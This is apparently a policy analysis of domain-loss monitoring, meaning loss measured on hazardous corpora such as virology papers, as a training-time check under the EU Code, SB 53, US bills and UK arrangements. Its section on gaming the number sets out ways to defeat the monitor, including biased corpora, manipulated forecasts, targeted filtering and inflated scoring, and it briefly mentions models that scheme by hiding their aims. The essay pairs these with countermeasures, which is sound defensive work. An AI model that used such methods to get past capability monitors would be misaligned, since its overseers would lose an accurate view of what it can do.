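The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define by criteria such as time, training compute or stage of development. These evaluations may be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Depending on the results, the developer then tests more thoroughly or carries out a full risk assessment.

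Domain loss should qualify as one of these lighter tests. The Code's examples of evaluation methods do not include loss, but the list is not exhaustive and the Code defines evaluation broadly. A developer could not use domain loss alone to define its risk tiers, the levels of danger at which it must add safeguards. The Code requires developers to define these tiers by what a model can do, and allows other metrics only as a supplement.

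The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, would probably see the readings late. Signatories give the office their safety framework, which must describe and justify the trigger points, within five business days of approving it. The results go into a separate report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer first sends an interim version. That report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the model's risks, and the developer first judges which results are relevant. The office can also request detailed results, and the provision does not tie such requests to a model's release. An official who learned from the framework that a developer was tracking domain loss could therefore try asking for the readings during training.

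The wait could be long. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Pretraining took place before that.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Prominent developers must publish documents about their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties (TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025)). Large developers also send that office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer could name domain loss as a trigger in its published framework, and the state could then hold it to that commitment. But an unexpected fall in loss harms nobody,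 so it would hardly count as an incident, and the state might learn of it only through one of those summaries.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they know most about the risks, while public bodies check their claims. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Domain loss partly suits this approach because it would give the state a continuous record instead of a few test results. But someone outside the company would have to be able to check that record, which is hard.

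The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is one of the three main bills in Congress. Its July text, since revised, covers companies that have trained "or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company could fall under the law before its model is finished. A half-trained checkpoint might not count as a frontier model, however, because the definition requires someone to have made the model available or used it in commerce. Large developers would have to set risk thresholds and explain how they use them to decide on release and internal use. Private verifiers, licensed by the government, would propose their own metrics for judging the largest developers, so a verifier could adopt domain loss without waiting for Congress to name it. The official in charge could prescribe the format of reports.

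The other two bills appeared in the first days of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes both. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which puts the main check at the end of training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Enforcing such a bound would require measuring growth while it happens, so this provision is the most likely to create demand for a measure like domain loss. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

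The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also runs a de facto licensing system for new models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system covers anything that happens during training.

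Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including insufficient control over training, containment and internal use before release. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation for access, which the committee notes is not guaranteed before release. Developers could report domain loss to the institute today, but only voluntarily.

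### What a report would have to contain

A loss figure means very little by itself. Suppose two developers, A and B, each measure their model's loss on the same virology corpus at the same stage of training. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain loss, nats per token | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| Average bytes per token | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Domain loss, bits per byte | 0.609 | 0.660 |
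| Forecast, bits per byte | 0.612 | 0.690 |
| Gap below forecast | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Gap on the matched harmless corpus | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Gap that sets off an alarm | 0.012 | 0.012 |

A's model predicts virology papers better than B's. In bits per byte, A's loss is 1.90 / 0.693 / 4.5 = 0.609 and B's is 1.60 / 0.693 / 3.5 = 0.660. An official who saw only the first row would conclude that B's model was much better, because that row doesn't account for B's shorter tokens.

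A's loss is almost exactly what its developer forecast, while B's is 0.030 bits per byte below its forecast, well past the alarm limit. B's loss on the matched corpus is close to its forecast, so the model has probably improved at virology in particular. Under the simple power law used earlier, with an exponent of 0.05, B's model predicts the virology corpus as well as an ordinary model trained with about 2.4 times the compute.

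An agency should want to know about both models. B's model is surprising, but A's may contain more knowledge of virology, and a system that reported only surprises would omit A's model.

The comparison works only because A and B scored the same documents. If A had used laboratory protocols and B had used review articles, converting to bits per byte would not have made their losses comparable. The holder will replace documents in the corpus over time, and two developers may use different versions, so each report has to identify its version.

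To show uncertainty, the report also needs the spread of the change in loss across documents and the errors of past forecasts. B's gap of 0.030 would be unremarkable if its earlier forecasts had typically missed by 0.040. The median change per document is also worth including because it would show whether a few leaked documents had caused the whole drop.

Finally, the developer should describe the stage of training, including how many tokens the model has processed, the current learning rate, whether the data mixture has changed and whether post-training has begun. All of this would fit on a page, and software could fill in most of it.

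### Publish, report in confidence or report only alarms

Publishing the whole record would let outside researchers check the forecasts and compare developers. The obvious objection is that it would also expose trade secrets. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), which proposes that outsiders study how a model develops during post-training, distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences. Limits on how much data leaves a building protect only the first kind. A loss curve is the second kind, and together with the compute used so far, it would show competitors how efficiently the developer trains its models.

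Developers may exaggerate how much a finished model's losses reveal, since OpenAI has chosen to publish them for its own models. But a loss curve from a training run in progress would reveal more about the next product. Publishing losses would also rank models by their knowledge of pathogens, which would help anyone deciding which model to misuse or steal.

Confidential reporting avoids most of this, and part of the legal framework for it already exists. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that developers send to the AI Office, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for secure submission and the protection of trade secrets. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) also relies on confidential federal disclosure in its blueprint for overseeing frontier developers.

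An agency that received full records could pool and compare runs across developers, which no single developer can do. Few developers have the 19 past runs needed for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but five developers with four runs each would together have 20. Their runs differ in data and design, so the agency would first have to check that the forecast errors are similar across developers, but even a rough pooled record would be better than four runs. The agency could also notice if three developers' losses fell unexpectedly in the same month. That would suggest a common cause, such as hazardous papers in a dataset they had all downloaded.

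The third option is to report only that the loss has crossed a preset limit. This reveals the least, but its usefulness depends entirely on the limit, and a developer that sets its own can choose one that the loss will never cross. Agreeing on a common limit could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. An agency that received no report also could not tell whether the loss had stayed within the limit or the developer had switched off the monitor.

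The best option seems to be for the developer to give regulators the full record confidentially and notify them immediately if the loss crosses the limit. After releasing the model, the developer could publish its method and the accuracy of its past forecasts, since the information would then be less valuable to competitors.

### False alarms, small developers and false reassurance

Most alarms would be false if real jumps are rare. A developer that expected every reported alarm to bring bad publicity or a frozen training run would have a strong incentive to widen its limit until the alarms stopped. Reporting an alarm therefore has to do the developer little harm. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the same principle would make sense here.

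For smaller developers, most of the expense is in preparing the monitor. A small company is unlikely to have virologists to choose the documents, security for the corpus, or 19 past training runs. A shared corpus and a pooled forecast would remove much of this expense.

The bills and codes generally exempt small companies or require less of them. The EU Code lets them submit less detailed reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that under the FRONTIER Act's July text, any developer above 10^26 operations would have to file transparency and incident reports. Only those with at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit.

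Those exemptions are a poor fit for domain loss reporting, because a loss alarm would be more useful to companies that trail the leaders. Specialised models could fall outside the rules entirely. Training the largest protein model in the filtering experiments took less than a ten-thousandth of the computation set by the FRONTIER threshold. A voluntary service that scored small developers' models for free might therefore be more useful than a requirement on large developers.

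A monitor that raises no alarm could also mislead officials into thinking a model is safe. If Moonshot had reported only the pretraining loss of Kimi K3, a regulator would have learned nothing about the hacking ability that the model's successor gained in post-training.

A provision in the EU Code could make this worse. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer can then skip some duties, including giving independent evaluators free access after release. If regulators accepted domain loss as the only such benchmark, a model could qualify because its loss had barely changed, even though reinforcement learning had made it far more capable. The other conditions might prevent this, since they exclude models with known differences that could materially increase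 the risk. The simplest protection is a rule that domain loss can justify adding tests but never removing them.

### How a developer could game the number

A developer could avoid alarms by measuring loss on introductions and literature reviews, where it would barely change as the model gained practical knowledge. A third party should therefore choose the documents, or draw them at random from a field that the regulator has defined.

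A developer could train earlier models on the corpus, which would lower the forecast for the next model and conceal a real jump, just as accidental leakage can. Training only the new model on the corpus would instead set off the alarm by lowering its loss. Fitting the forecast only to the developer's most successful runs would also make it too low, whether or not the developer meant to mislead. To prevent this selective fitting, the agency could fit the forecast itself from all the runs the developer has reported, and have the developer file the result before training starts.

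Filtering training data against the corpus is harder to judge. Removing hazardous text is a real safety measure, and a high domain loss is then a sign that it worked. But a developer could remove only the papers that closely resemble the reference documents and keep the rest of the field. The loss would stay high even though the model learned much of the same material from other papers.

A second corpus that the developer has never had access to would help to expose this. Suppose filtering raises the loss on the known corpus by 0.20 nats. If the loss on a hidden corpus from the same field rises by 0.18, the filter has probably removed the subject. If it rises by only 0.03, the filter has mostly removed documents that look like the known corpus.

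A developer could also raise the loss without removing any knowledge. For example, the scoring software could spread probability more evenly over all possible tokens, which would leave the model's top choice unchanged but raise its loss on well-predicted text. Training can produce a more elaborate version of this effect. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, most of the extra loss was short-lived. An inspector who suspected this could briefly train a copy of the model on harmless text and measure the loss again. A large drop in domain loss would suggest that the model had kept the knowledge.

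All of this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Apollo Research describes how a developer may respond to each bad reading during post-training with a reasonable fix, such as new training examples, and end up selecting for a model that produces good readings. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developer, but a team that adjusted its biology data after every loss alarm would face the same problem. Apollo proposes that developers log what they saw and how they responded. For domain loss, they could record every change they made to the data after checking the loss, so that a reviewer could judge how well it still measures knowledge.

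### Third-party scoring and zero-knowledge proofs

Apollo describes two ways for outsiders to test checkpoints: the evaluator can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or the developer can give the evaluator direct access. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can follow up on odd results, but it argues that developers could start running fixed tests immediately. Either could happen alongside training without delaying a release. To measure domain loss with fixed tests, the evaluator would have to give the developer the corpus. With direct access, the developer would see any text the evaluator submits, unless a secure enclave or similar arrangement keeps each side's information hidden from the other.

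Random inspection would take less work than having a third party score every checkpoint. The developer would keep the checkpoint used for each reading and save a cryptographic fingerprint of it at the time. An inspector would later pick some checkpoints at random, confirm that their fingerprints match and score them again. A real jump tends to persist, so a developer hiding one would have to falsify every later reading as well. If the jump came four fifths of the way through the run, a fifth of the readings would be false, and an inspector who checked ten at random would have a 1 − 0.8^10 = 89 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspector would also need evidence that the saved checkpoints came from the real training run, and comparing the last one with the released model would help.

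Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for some of that trust, because they let one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer would first publish a commitment to the model, which fixes the parameters without disclosing them, and the corpus holder would do the same for the text. Software would then compute the loss, turn the calculation into a system of equations, and use those equations to generate a short proof. An agency could check the proof in seconds without seeing the parameters or the documents.

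The time needed to compute a proof is still a serious obstacle. zkLLM, a 2024 system from researchers at the University of Waterloo, took just under 15 minutes on one graphics chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If each pass covers 2,000 tokens and the time grows in proportion to the model's size, proving the loss of a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 million tokens would take one chip about 40 days, or eight chips about five days. The same eight chips could compute the loss without a proof in about a minute. Newer systems are probably faster, but the time would have to fall enormously before a developer could prove a thousand readings in every run. It might already be acceptable for one or two disputed checkpoints, or for a small random sample of the documents.

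In the standard form of these proofs, whoever produces the proof must hold all the secret inputs, so either the developer would need the corpus or the corpus holder would need the model. Splitting the work between them would require more cryptography and computation. The proof would also show only that a particular model has a particular loss. It could not show that the company is training that model, that the documents are a fair sample of virology, or that nobody has used them to filter the training data. Random inspections and a corpus chosen by outsiders would still be necessary, and they may be enough without the proof.

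### What an agency would do with an alarm

An agency that received B's report would first look for an ordinary explanation. It would ask whether B had changed its data mixture or learning rate, compare the median change with the average, and have the corpus holder score the checkpoint on reserve documents. If the drop disappeared on those documents, leakage would be the likely cause. These checks take hours and would probably resolve many of the false alarms.

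If the drop remained, the agency would ask B to run its automated biology benchmarks on the latest checkpoint and to tighten security around the parameters until the results came in. It might also ask for a bottleneck assessment, which could take a couple of weeks. Training could normally continue, because an alarm based on loss alone is weak evidence of danger. The agency would have better grounds to intervene if the benchmark scores also rose unexpectedly.

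The regulator's powers would then depend on the country. Signatories of the EU Code have agreed to proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable, so the AI Office could ask B to justify continuing. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the law passed. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would go to court to stop development. Britain's AI Security Institute could offer to help with the testing but could not compel B to accept.

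Staffing may limit an agency as much as the law does. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Loss alarms would add work during training, most of it on cases that turn out to be harmless. They could also help a small team decide which developer to call first, as long as someone on the team could understand the reports.

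After the tests, the agency should record whether it found dangerous capabilities and share the result with whoever maintains the forecast. If it found none after an alarm, that result would help set a better limit for the next run. The agency would also need to test some models that had not triggered an alarm, to find out what the monitor had missed.
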